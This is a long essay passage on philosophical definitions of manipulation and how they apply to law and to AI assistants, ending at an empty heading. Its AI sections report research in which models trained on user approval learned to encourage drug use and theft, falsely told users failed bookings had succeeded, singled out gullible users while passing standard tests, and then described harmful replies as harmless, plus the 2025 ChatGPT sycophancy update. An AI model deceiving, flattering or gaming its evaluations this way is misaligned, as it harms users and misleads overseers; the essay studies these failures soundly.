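Noggle judges manipulation by the manipulator's own standards for two reasons. He wants manipulation to work like lying, where a person who asserts something he believes is false is lying even if it turns out to be true. He also thinks forbidding manipulation makes little sense unless people can tell when they are doing it, which they can by examining their own intentions.

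By these standards, whether the reply about the tax is manipulative depends on what the campaign group believes, which the voter can't see. Noggle counts deliberately leaving out a relevant fact as manipulation, as when a charity fails to mention that most donations go on salaries and other overheads. A campaign group therefore manipulates the voter if it thinks the estimate about small firms is relevant and has its voter guide omit it. If the group honestly believes that the estimate is worthless and would only mislead her, the same reply does not manipulate her.

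On Noggle's account, a sincere racist who stirs up fears he considers justified isn't a manipulator. Noggle accepts this because he thinks sincere influence isn't manipulative, just as an honest mistake isn't a lie. He adds that a sincere racist may be worse than a manipulator who only pretends to be racist. Other philosophers, including Jason Hanna, would ask whether the fear is in fact unjustified. Their test gives a more natural verdict on the racist, but a court applying it would have to rule on which political fears are justified.

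Another objection, from Gorin, is that some manipulators want people to do what they should do, and so aren't leading them away from an ideal. Noggle partly answers this in a footnote, where he allows that someone may induce a faulty state of mind as a step towards a better one. A doctor who makes a patient more afraid than the risk warrants is therefore still manipulating him, even if the fear saves his life.

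Barnhill's earlier definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes, is close to Noggle's but adds that the target must fall short of the ideals in ways that typically don't serve her interests, or probably don't in the circumstances. In court, this condition would have the same drawback as a requirement of harm, because the health ministry could argue that its invented vaccination claim had protected children from measles.

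Nagging and sulking are difficult for any account that treats manipulation as trickery. Tonya may give in to Irving because she knows he will sulk otherwise, without holding any false belief. In a 2025 book that the Stanford Encyclopedia discusses, Noggle answers that pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgement, which philosophers call akrasia. Adopting a false belief and acting against one's judgement are both mistakes, so he now defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing mistakes. The encyclopedia questions whether pressure always works this way, since a parent who buys a phone to end a teenager's nagging may have judged that peace was worth the money.

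### Influence as pressure

Some philosophers think of manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion, and nagging is a central example. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an early version of this view, which Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King developed in medical ethics. In their example, a doctor makes it clear that she will be upset if her patient doesn't take a drug. He isn't convinced that he should, but he takes it to stay on good terms with her. He could refuse, so she hasn't coerced him, but refusing would be awkward.

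Michael Kligman and Charles Culver define influence as manipulative when the influencer no longer mainly wants to convince someone in good faith, and deliberately puts pressure on whichever of that person's motives will work. It becomes coercion when the pressure is so strong that no rational person could reasonably be expected to resist it.

Pressure can't define all manipulation, because Iago puts no pressure on Othello and the reply about the tax puts none on the voter. Most supporters of the pressure account agree, and claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation. Some pressure is also legitimate. A friend who truthfully tells you she will be hurt if you miss her wedding puts pressure on you, but she also gives you a good reason to go. Joel Rudinow argues that pressure is manipulative only when the influencer aims it at a weakness they think will leave the target unable to resist.

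An assistant that answers questions exerts little pressure, because the user loses nothing by disagreeing. A companion app would exert more pressure if it answered every goodbye with a message saying how lonely it would be. Many users would know that the message was only a program's output, but some of them would still stay.

### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence, meaning that the target isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. The paper adds that online manipulation works by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how people make decisions. Suppose an app infers from a user's late-night messages that he is worried about his rent, and picks that moment to show him a party's promise to freeze rents. He reads the promise but doesn't know why it appeared just then, so he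 has no reason to be on his guard.

But some manipulation is open. One of Sunstein's examples is a father who wants his adult child to visit him. He says that he raised the child for all those years, that it wasn't always much fun, and that he may not live a lot longer. The child knows what the father wants and how he is trying to get it.

Radim Belohrad replies that the manipulator must hide his intention, and Gregory Whitfield that he must at least be able to deny it plausibly. But the Stanford Encyclopedia points out that a teenager who nags for a new phone doesn't hide his intention. A bolder reply is that open guilt-tripping isn't manipulation. On this view, once the child sees what the father is doing, she can weigh it like any other consideration, and if she gives in, the choice is still hers, though perhaps a bad one. Noggle rejected this idea in 1996 because people can be well aware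 that someone is playing on their emotions and still give in. He seems right about that, which is another reason to doubt that disclosure is enough.

Supporters of the account also have to specify what the target must be able to see. If she has to understand the psychological mechanism, nearly all conversation is manipulative, because hardly anyone knows why one phrase moves them more than another. If she only has to know that someone is influencing her, the partisan voter guide is acceptable, since any reader expects an answer to have some influence. The most workable requirement is that she can see the influencer's aim. The campaign group hides that it wants her to vote for the tax, whereas the whole class can see the aim of a teacher who picks vivid examples.

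### One definition or a cluster of features

None of these definitions covers every tactic that Irving might use. Rudinow combined two of them, holding that manipulation involves either deception or playing on a supposed weakness. This covers many more cases but doesn't explain why we call both "manipulation". Michael Klenk focuses instead on the manipulator's attitude, and identifies manipulation with carelessness about whether an influence reveals reasons.

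According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Cohen (2025) describes manipulation through a list of features, such as exploiting psychological vulnerabilities, a lack of transparency, and effects that the target doesn't want. None of these is essential. An influence comes closer to a clear case of manipulation the more of them it has and the more strongly it has them, but there is no sharp boundary.

Shaheed's four factors have the same structure, since their weight varies from case to case. If Cohen is right, the looseness of the legal test may be due to the nature of manipulation rather than a lack of effort by lawyers. But a loose test is awkward for an absolute right, which needs a point at which influence becomes a violation. Sunstein, who proposes a legal right against certain forms of manipulation, thinks an approximate definition is good enough if it picks out the forms that governments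 should regulate. Such a definition would suit a statute about hidden fees better than a treaty article that forbids every interference with opinion.

### What manipulation is and when it is wrong

Whether an influence is manipulative is a separate question from whether it is wrong. People often confuse the two because calling someone manipulative is usually a criticism. Some treat the criticism as part of the word's meaning, as it is with "cruel". Sunstein would rather define manipulation first and judge it afterwards. He thinks a manipulative act can be good, for example when a man manipulates his wife to reduce a serious risk to her health. The philosopher Allen Wood also prefers a neutral definition, because he thinks moral arguments should rest on facts about the situation rather than on words that already imply a moral judgment.

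The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. Few philosophers think he acts wrongly on balance, but they disagree about whether his manipulation is wrong at all. If manipulation is always wrong to some extent (*pro tanto* wrong), the lives he saves outweigh the wrong, but he should have used an honest method if he had one. If manipulation is only presumed to be wrong (*prima facie* wrong), the presumption may not hold, as when a footballer feints or a play moves its audience to tears. Parmer, in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, distinguishes exceptions, where other considerations outweigh the wrong, from exemptions, where there is no wrong to outweigh. The footballer has an exemption, but the interrogator may have only an exception.

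Cohen defines manipulation broadly enough to include using charm to calm someone's insecurities at a party, so he can deny that it is even typically bad. Patricia Greenspan gives the example of Tom Sawyer, who pretends to enjoy whitewashing a fence and so tricks his friends, harmlessly, into paying him to let them do it.

Philosophers also disagree about why manipulation is wrong when it is. Harm can't be the whole explanation, since people object to manipulation that benefits them. Many say manipulation undermines autonomy. Sarah Buss replies that manipulators leave their targets to make their own choices, and that autonomous people would accept a good deal of manipulation, for example in courtship. Renzo's explanation fits opinion formation better. He argues that a manipulator uses a person's ability to respond to reasons for his own purposes, and so uses her as a means even if he wants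 what is best for her. The owner of the news app does this to the retired teacher. The teacher thinks carefully about the scandals he reads about, and the owner's plan depends on that.

Sophie Gibert holds that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right. If she is correct, lawyers can't use manipulation to explain what freedom of thought forbids, because they would first have to know which influences infringe a right. The challenge for Gibert is to identify, in every clearly wrongful case, an infringed right that we have independent grounds to believe in.

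### Justified manipulation and a right without exceptions

All four definitions leave room for justified manipulation, since none of them mentions justification. Even Noggle, who thinks manipulation always degrades its target, says the degradation may not be decisive. Gorin considers a severely depressed patient whose doctor frames a decision so that she chooses what she would want when well. He thinks this is manipulation but not wrong, because her illness has made her less responsive to reasons and she herself has good reason to make that choice. Only the views that manipulation is wrong absolutely or by definition would rule out every justification, and neither is common.

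If the right is absolute, by contrast, and manipulation interferes with thought, then the interrogator has violated the terrorist's rights and the doctor has violated the patient's. A lawyer who finds this hard to accept can't appeal to the lives saved. She would have to argue that no interference took place, perhaps because the interrogator changed what the terrorist decided to say and not what the terrorist believed. But he may well have changed that decision by changing the terrorist's beliefs.

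The example also weakens the claim that emergencies give governments reason to read minds but not to alter them, because the official saves a city by altering what a suspect thinks and feels. It still falls far short of giving governments a reason to change anyone's political views.

A philosopher, like a court dealing with a qualified right, can use a broad definition of manipulation and ask about justification afterwards. An absolute right allows no justification, so a court that applied Cohen's definition to one would have to treat Tom Sawyer's trick as a human rights violation. The law on absolute rights can therefore use only part of what philosophers call manipulation. Bublitz's threshold of seriousness is one way to select that part, and another is to forbid only forms that could never be justified.

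### How the accounts match the legal factors

Hidden influence corresponds to the legal factor of concealment. Shaheed asks whether a reasonable person would be aware of the intended influence, while Susser and colleagues ask whether the actual target is aware of it. On their account, a naive user may therefore count as manipulated even when a court would say that she should have noticed. Legal scholars also often define manipulation as hidden influence. *AI Manipulation and Individual Autonomy* (Cheong, 2024) cites Helen Norton, who describes manipulation as covertly influencing a listener's decisions for the speaker's advantage. None of these definitions covers the father's open guilt trip.

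The idea that manipulation bypasses reason corresponds to consent, and to the AI Act's condition that a technique impair people's ability to make an informed decision. Many medical ethicists hold that a patient's consent isn't valid if the doctor got it by manipulation. That makes sense, since a person can't properly agree to something she had no chance to think about. But the law then shares the account's difficulty with manipulation that works through good reasons. If a voter guide gives two months of fair answers to build up trust for a slanted one, none of the fair answers impairs anyone's decision.

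Pressure often comes from someone with more power, but not always. The Greek airmen found it hard to walk away from an officer, and the patient found it hard to refuse a doctor who would be upset. But teenagers also pressure their peers to smoke, and Greenspan observes that people in subordinate positions may manipulate others because they can't pursue their aims openly. A court that used unequal power as its only test would overlook the teenagers and might mistake a manipulative subordinate for the victim.

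Trickery has no clear legal counterpart. Fraud is the closest, and the AI Act also mentions deceptive techniques, but both are mainly about misleading people. Noggle's account also covers someone who inflates an emotion, or who draws attention to a true fact he considers irrelevant. Suppose a campaigner believes that crime is falling and has little to do with the election. At a rally, she describes three recent murders accurately and at length, because frightened people tend to vote for her party. A court applying Shaheed's factors would find little wrong with this, because the audience came by choice, knows that she wants their votes and can leave at any time, and the court could not measure a changed vote as a harm. On Noggle's account she is manipulating her listeners, because she is trying to make them feel a fear that she thinks is unwarranted.

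Noggle suggests that the law forbids little manipulation beyond fraud and perjury partly because outsiders can rarely find out what a manipulator thinks his target ought to believe and feel. He would rather encourage people to examine their own intentions than punish them for manipulation. This evidence is sometimes easier to get when the manipulator uses an AI assistant. If the campaigner had instructed a model to dwell on the murders even though crime was down, an investigator could read in her own words that she thought the fear was unwarranted.

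## Whether a system without intentions can manipulate

A campaigner who tells a model to dwell on murders leaves a record of what she wanted. Often nobody has given such an instruction, and then it is hard to say who manipulated the user, or whether anyone did. Noggle's trickery account requires an intention to lead someone astray, and many other accounts require some kind of intention, so under these accounts a system without intentions cannot manipulate anyone.

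1. Nobody manipulates without intending something.
2. Language models do not intend anything.
3. Therefore language models do not manipulate.

If manipulation requires intention and models have none, a model that has learned to flatter lonely users into staying online manipulates no one, provided nobody at the company planned it. People who reject that conclusion can deny that manipulation requires intention, or argue that models have intentions in some useful sense. Others accept the conclusion and look for a human manipulator at the developer or the operator.

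### How manipulation can arise without a plan

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways in which a model can learn to manipulate people without anyone wanting it to. Models learn from novels and internet text, which contain plenty of manipulation to imitate. Developers also train models on human approval, which a model can win by manipulating people.

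Developers usually train assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict which reply they prefer, and the developer trains the assistant to score well with that model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) treats the last step as a trade-off between raising the reward and staying close to the original model. In the standard solution, training multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the reply's reward and β is how strongly training favors reward over staying close to the original model, then rescales the results to add up to one. For example, a model might start out equally likely to correct a user's false belief or endorse it, with endorsement earning one extra point of reward because people like to hear that they are right. Training would then make endorsement about 2.7 times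 as likely as correction if β is 1, and about 20 times as likely if β is 3.

Measurements of real models are consistent with this account. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of 17 models in which alignment tuning, which is meant to make models behave well, increased sycophancy, while larger size and reasoning training made models more resistant to it. It also cites tests of 11 models that, in 48% of cases, affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user had taken.

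### Training a model on users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested how far training on user feedback could lead a model to manipulate users. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users. The conversations began from about 128,000 prompts in four settings: talking to a therapist, booking a trip, asking for advice about a risky act, and asking about politics.

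Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the therapy setting, the model learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal, because those users rewarded encouragement. In the booking setting, the tool always failed, and users disliked hearing about it. The model learned to tell them the booking had gone through, or to talk them out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. On politics, it learned to agree strongly with users, however extreme their views.

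In another experiment in the therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful replies. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged their worst ideas, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model.

Mixing in safety data did little to reduce the problem in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75% of the training material. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but in the booking setting it replaced false confirmations with more attempts to talk users out of the trip, which are harder to notice.

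The users were simulated, and the researchers designed their feedback to be exploitable. The experiments therefore show what training on approval can produce, not how often it happens in products. The models were also small by today's standards, although the researchers found the same pattern in a model more than three times as large.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

A milder version of the problem reached the public in April 2025 through an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million.

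According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. It combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the company's early assessment, these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

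Before the release, the model did well in the standard tests, and the users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company's release process had no specific test for sycophancy. The company launched the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

Nobody at OpenAI appears to have wanted ChatGPT to flatter users, and the company's Model Spec discouraged flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that many users believed OpenAI had made ChatGPT sycophantic on purpose to keep people engaged, while others thought the sycophancy was a by-product of training. By the company's account, it looks more like negligence than trickery.

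### Manipulation as indifference

Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* defines manipulation in general as negligence, and Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* gives the fullest definition. Someone acts manipulatively if he aims to make another person do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregards whether that method reveals to her any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it. A salesman who flatters a customer because flattery sells cars is manipulating her even if the car suits her, because he would have flattered her whether or not it did.

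The word "aims" still seems to require an intention. Klenk (2024, *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*) therefore allows the aim to be a function. A video site's "watch next" button has the function of keeping people watching, whatever its designers had in mind. If the site selects videos because they hold attention, rather than because they give the viewer a reason to watch, the button works manipulatively. The same reasoning applies when a shopkeeper lets software test versions of a web page and adopt whichever sells most, without noticing that the winning version makes subscriptions exhausting to cancel.

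This fits the flattering models well. Training favoured their replies because users approved of them, whether or not the replies gave those users good reason to feel reassured.

But an indifference standard may count too much as manipulation. Most sellers don't choose their methods to reveal reasons, and neither do parents getting a toddler into a coat. Klenk replies that manipulation isn't always wrong, but a court applying an absolute right can't give that answer.

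The objection is stronger for AI. Suppose a model trained on approval gives our voter a balanced explanation of the tax because users like balanced explanations. Training on approval explains this reply just as it explains flattery, so on a strict reading the model manipulates her even though it tells her what she needs to know. Klenk concedes that generative AI might necessarily be manipulative, which would make the account useless for separating legitimate from illegitimate uses. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, still lists this as a key challenge.

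A reply's function can also be unclear. If an answer about the tax leans one way only because the training text did, it arguably has no function of changing anyone's vote, so its influence is accidental and the account excludes it. But if we say the answer functions to satisfy the user, it does have an aim. Klenk suggests comparing the actual reply with the one the system would have given if it had aimed to reveal reasons. A large difference suggests indifference to revealing reasons, though ignorance could also explain it.

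### Definitions without intention

Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and Michaelson develop another intention-free view in their chapter *Manipulative Machines* (2022). A shorter piece about it, *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, uses the example of a man called Daniel to illustrate the main difficulty. Another person's behaviour fills him with a sudden desire to get drunk and relive the early excitement of a former relationship. This bypasses his rational decision-making, but the other person hasn't manipulated him. A definition that merely drops intention would seem to count it as manipulation.

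The four philosophers think they can either revise the definition until it covers algorithms but not Daniel's case, or admit that we don't really know what we mean when we say that machines manipulate us. They are optimistic about revising it. Klenk describes their perspective as related to his own, and function does seem to separate the cases. A feed that keeps showing Daniel pictures of parties because they hold his attention has a function that the other person's behaviour lacks. But this revision would still require deciding what a system's function is, which is difficult.

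Cheong looks at outcomes instead. On this view, an AI system manipulates users if it subtly and covertly influences their thoughts, decisions or beliefs without their full awareness. This covers the one-sided reply about the tax, whether the slant came from an operator or from training. Like the strictest version of the hidden-influence account, it may also cover most good explanations.

A definition this broad might still suit a rule for machines. In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney argues that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards against manipulation than we ordinarily apply to people. A developer could adopt such a standard without implying that each breach is a human rights violation.

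### Intent as a pattern of behaviour

Carroll and colleagues keep intent but give it a functional meaning. It is one of four dimensions along which they describe manipulation by AI:

- **Incentives.** A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. One can draw a diagram of causes and look for a path that runs from the system's reply, through the user's mood or beliefs, to the reward.
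- **Intent.** A system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. This implies nothing about its moral status.
- **Covertness.** This is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
- **Harm.** One proposal is to ask whether the person would have been better off without the system's action.

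An incentive alone isn't enough, because a system may never learn to act on it. Intent is meant to pick out the systems that reliably act on their incentives. Under one test the paper discusses, a system intends a result if it has alternatives, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it.

It is hard to tell whether a model foresees anything. The model that singled out gullible users looks as if it was planning, but training could also have given it two habits, one for each kind of user, without any planning. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that researchers don't agree on how to measure intent. They also see a problem with ignoring intent, since a system that tried a manipulative reply once, at random, during training would then count as a manipulator.

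Their treatment of covertness is less convincing. They argue that someone who knows about an influence is being persuaded if she assents to it and coerced if she doesn't, so they can't count the father's open guilt trip as manipulation. Klenk adds that if manipulation has to be hidden, a victim can end it by noticing it. Governments might then find it easier to tell the public to be more alert than to regulate companies.

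### Someone else's intention

A simpler approach is to keep intention in the definition of manipulation and look for a person who has it. When a campaign group secretly tells its AI voter guide to favour a tax, the group is the manipulator and the model is its instrument. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from that user, and cites experiments in which AI agents with hidden incentives changed people's beliefs during everyday advice conversations. If an operator supplies the hidden incentive, the intention is the operator's.

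The April 2025 update is a harder case because there was apparently no such person. Carroll and colleagues hold that designers remain responsible for the safety of their systems, however unpredictable the systems become, and OpenAI accepted that it was responsible for interpreting user feedback correctly. But a restaurant that serves bad fish is responsible for making its customers ill even if it didn't mean to. Likewise, if designers are responsible for a system's effects, they should fix the problem and perhaps pay for the harm, but it doesn't follow that anyone manipulated the users.

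The law doesn't always require intent. Carroll and colleagues note that financial market manipulation must be intentional to be unlawful in the United States, but not in the United Kingdom. The EU's AI Act covers effects as well as objectives, though for an ordinary chat it would normally still require a purposeful technique. In the case of the Greek airmen, the European Court of Human Rights let the state punish officers who may not have realised they were applying pressure.

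A developer can honestly call a slant in its system an accident if nobody has measured it yet. Once the developer's own tests have revealed the slant, leaving it in place is a choice, and the test results are evidence of that choice.

### Checking means instead of motives

A rule such as "do not intend to manipulate" does little to help an assistant with the voter's question. The rule forbids nothing if the assistant has no intentions, and if it has something like intentions, it may have no reliable way to observe them.

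The assistant can examine its means more easily, because they are mostly in the draft. It can check whether it has left out the official estimate about small firms, praised the voter for no reason, or relied on a fear that the facts don't support. It can also use Klenk's comparison and ask how the answer would differ if its only purpose were to show her the reasons for and against the tax.

The system can also ask whether it would be willing to tell the user how it chose its answer. Admitting "I mentioned only the supporters because the owner of this service asked me to" would ruin the effect of the one-sided reply, which is a good sign that something is wrong with the reply. An answer would lose nothing if the system explained, "I put schools first because most of the money goes to them."

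Neither check is enough alone. A guilt trip can still work after it is disclosed, as the father's does. And readers cannot always tell from a text alone whether it is manipulative. Klenk points out that "you promised to give it to me!" may be part of a guilt trip or of an innocent conversation. An assistant therefore has to consider the user's request and the operator's instructions as well as its own draft.

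It is uncertain whether a model can accurately report even its means. Williams and colleagues had one of their trained models write out its reasoning before replying. In that reasoning, the model almost always defended harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading her situation. When asked afterwards to justify its harmful replies, it described them as harmless. The researchers add that written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced a reply. Their evidence is qualitative and comes from a small 2024 model, but it shows how a self-check can fail, because the training that distorts an answer may also distort the model's judgement of it.

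Another reason to judge influence by its means rather than its motives is that other people can check the means. A developer can ask a model the same question for two users who differ only in how gullible they seem, as Williams and colleagues did, and compare the replies. If the user who seems more gullible gets worse advice, the developer has found a fault it can try to correct, whatever reasons the model gives.

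## The rules developers write for their models

A developer that finds its model giving worse advice to gullible users needs a standard for correcting it. OpenAI's published standard is the Model Spec, and Anthropic's is Claude's constitution. Constantin reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) that Microsoft published its own rulebook in September 2026.

These documents affect assistants more directly than any treaty does. OpenAI trains its models to follow the Spec, and Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes the constitution as a crucial part of training that "directly shapes Claude's behavior". A general comment from the UN Human Rights Committee affects an assistant only if a developer decides to act on it. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) observe in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that developers have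 little independent guidance for writing such documents.

### From changing minds to steering

OpenAI's first Model Spec, released in May 2024, included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind" (reproduced in Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*). In OpenAI's illustration, a user insists that the earth is flat and asks the assistant not to argue, and the approved reply is that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs. Because the default was based on a reply's effect on the user, it discouraged sound corrections as much as manipulative ones. It came close to forbidding ordinary argument, which a test for legitimate influence must allow.

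By February 2025 OpenAI had a different rule. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes the aim as helping users make their own best decisions, partly by "avoiding steering users with an agenda". In the version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) forbids the assistant to steer a user in pursuit of an agenda of its own, directly or indirectly. Steering can include:

- psychological manipulation;
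- concealing relevant facts;
- emphasising some viewpoints and leaving out others;
- refusing to engage with controversial topics.

OpenAI's reason is that forming opinions is part of a person's autonomy. That is very close to the concern behind article 19(1) of the Covenant.

Parts of the list go further than the legal tests. Shaheed's factor of concealment covers hidden influence, while OpenAI's rule also covers hidden facts. A court might struggle to find anything wrong with the three true sentences in the one-sided reply about the tax. Under this list, however, the reply steers the user in two ways, by hiding an official estimate and the economists who oppose the measure, and by emphasising one viewpoint throughout.

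More surprisingly, the rule also covers refusals, which can influence a user's opinions even though silence looks like the safest way to leave them alone. If an assistant discusses the Harbour Party's scandals at length but declines to discuss those of its rivals, the user can infer something from the refusals, and she is left with only one party's failings to think about. Even an assistant that refuses every political question has an effect, since its users will get their information elsewhere or go without. The rule also discourages refusal where a developer might find it most tempting, such as when a regulator could fine it for unbalanced answers.

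The weak part of the rule is the phrase "of its own". If the reply about the tax leans one way because the training text did, the assistant probably has no agenda. If the campaign group behind the voter guide ordered the slant, the agenda belongs to the group. Taken literally, the ban on steering covers neither case. The list of forms is more useful than the ban because an assistant can check its draft for missing facts without working out whose purpose an omission serves.

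OpenAI partly closes the gap for operators. Its October 2025 text lets them limit an assistant's scope or set its tone for business reasons, but OpenAI expects them not to use this freedom to undermine a balanced perspective. That is weaker than a prohibition, and how much weaker depends on how the Spec ranks instructions.

### Who can set a rule aside

Every rule in the Spec has one of five levels of authority.

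| Level | Who can set the rule aside |
|---|---|
| Root | Nobody, through any message in a conversation |
| System | OpenAI, for example for a particular product or for younger users |
| Developer | An operator, explicitly |
| User | An operator or a user, explicitly |
| Guideline | An operator or a user, explicitly or by implication |

OpenAI puts as many rules as it can at the lowest level, to avoid being paternalistic. In its example of an implied override, a user who asks the assistant to talk like a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing without mentioning it.

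Whether a rule is a guideline or a user-level default matters a great deal for opinion formation. If balance on political questions were a guideline, an assistant that remembers a user complaining about taxes in four earlier conversations might infer that he would rather not hear the case for a new tax, and give him a one-sided answer he never asked for. A user-level default prevents this because the user has to ask explicitly for a one-sided answer.

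Operators outrank users when their instructions conflict. OpenAI gives operators wide latitude, trusting that those who impose "overly restrictive rules" on their users will be less competitive in an open market. This is plausible for visible restrictions. If a bank's help desk refuses to talk about anything except mortgages, customers will notice and some will complain. Competition does little to correct slanted answers, because users who don't notice the slant have no reason to leave.

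### The red line on manipulation

OpenAI places a few commitments, which it calls red-line principles, above its ranked rules and applies them to every deployment of its models, including operators' products. In one of these principles, in the October 2025 version, OpenAI promises not to let anyone use its models to exclude or manipulate people in a "targeted or scaled" way, to weaken their autonomy, or to reduce their part in civic life.

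The word "scaled" covers a problem that the legal thresholds miss: a slant that is too slight to violate any one voter's rights but reaches a million voters. A company that runs the model can look at all the conversations together.

The assistant can't do the same because it sees only its own conversation. OpenAI put the red lines in an overview written mainly for human readers, ahead of the direct instructions to the model, so they work chiefly as promises about what the company will permit. That is a sensible place for a rule about scale, but the overview doesn't define manipulation or say how many people it must affect to count as large-scale. An outsider would have to settle both points before holding OpenAI to the promise.

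OpenAI makes further promises for ChatGPT and its other consumer products. People should be able to learn the important rules behind a model's behaviour, and personalisation should never override a rule above the guideline level. OpenAI encourages operators to follow these principles but doesn't require them to. It points out that users can always turn to its own products for a transparent experience, but a voter who wrongly believes an operator's guide is neutral has no reason to switch.

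### What changed in October 2026

OpenAI published the eighth version of the Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models taking more consequential actions need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their instructions. The new version organises the rules around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

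Much of the Model Spec's substance stayed the same in the revision. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the red lines unchanged and the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. The heading "Seek the truth together" is gone, according to *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. But objectivity remains one of the stronger defaults. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that users and operators can explicitly ask the model to take a particular perspective, but that the model should not infer this wish from what they seem to want to hear.

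Under the value of human agency, the model should strengthen people's ability to understand their situation, judge it and act on it. If a user has said she wants to learn a skill and then asks the model to do the work for her, it should briefly explain the trade-off and let her choose. It should also encourage users' contact with other people where that suits their goals, and should not replace their relationships. OpenAI also warns against turning a request for help into an unwanted lecture.

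In one of the new examples, a user who once asked the model to stop him from ordering sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. Placing the order would ignore that request, and refusing outright would take it too far. In the approved reply, the model asks whether he means this as an exception or would like to wait a little before deciding, according to 日本時事新聞.

The same reasoning applies to opinions. Suppose our voter said in March that she wanted to hear both sides of everything before she voted, and in October she asks only for the case in favour of the tax. The assistant could give her that case and briefly offer to give the other side too. Silently adding the opposing case would be managing her, but giving only the case in favour would ignore what she had said about how she wanted to make up her mind.

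Mowshowitz also quotes a passage from OpenAI that is more important for opinion formation. OpenAI writes that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency by substituting its own judgement. A model may point out consequences the user has overlooked and help her reflect, but it must not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made.

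Under the new text, an assistant's prediction of what the voter would conclude doesn't justify steering her there. Even if it expects, perhaps correctly, that she would support the tax after studying it for a week, it shouldn't try to save her time by giving her only the facts that lead to that view. The decision is still hers, and she may not decide as predicted.

Mowshowitz's main complaint is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The lava cake example is one of these, since few people would defend either of the wrong replies. A harder example might involve a user who asks for an objective account of an issue on which experts agree but the public doesn't.

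### Legitimate means

Mowshowitz also contrasts the Spec's rules of action with the emphasis on character in Claude's constitution, and thinks the revision widened the difference. In the constitution, published in January 2026, Anthropic mostly explains its reasons instead of listing rules, but it is fairly definite about influence.

Anthropic wants Claude to change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as sharing evidence, giving demonstrations and making well-reasoned arguments. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. Anthropic's constitution for Claude rules out bribery and techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. It describes manipulation as influence by illegitimate means that bypass a person's rational agency. This resembles the simplest philosophical account of manipulation, but the constitution avoids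 that account's worst problem by allowing accurate and relevant appeals to emotion.

Anthropic's standard distinguishes honest emotional appeals from manipulative ones by whether the emotion fits the facts and is relevant to the decision. The film about texting while driving passes, because the danger is real and bears on whether viewers should put the phone away. The campaigner's use of three murders fails, because the fear she creates doesn't fit the facts. Noggle's trickery account gives the same two verdicts, but based on what the speaker believes. Because Anthropic's standard depends on the facts, it also condemns a sincere speaker who frightens people about nothing. This makes it suitable for an AI assistant, whose beliefs are hard to establish.

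The same standard helps with the pictures of diseased lungs on cigarette packets. They are accurate, because smoking does damage lungs, and relevant, because a person deciding whether to smoke has reason to care. A court can use accuracy and relevance to distinguish them from equally frightening pictures of a minority without considering the government's aims, which it may not do when applying an absolute right. A judge would still have to rule on what the facts are. This is easy for lungs, but with a tax or a border policy, the parties may be arguing about whether the fear is accurate.

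The constitution's rule against deception also forbids Claude from creating a false impression through technically true statements, selective emphasis or misleading implication. The one-sided reply about the tax violates this rule if it leaves the voter believing that economists agree, which is very likely when it mentions only the supporters. Anthropic's rule therefore leads to the same verdict on the reply as OpenAI's, whether or not the assistant had an agenda.

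### The disclosure test

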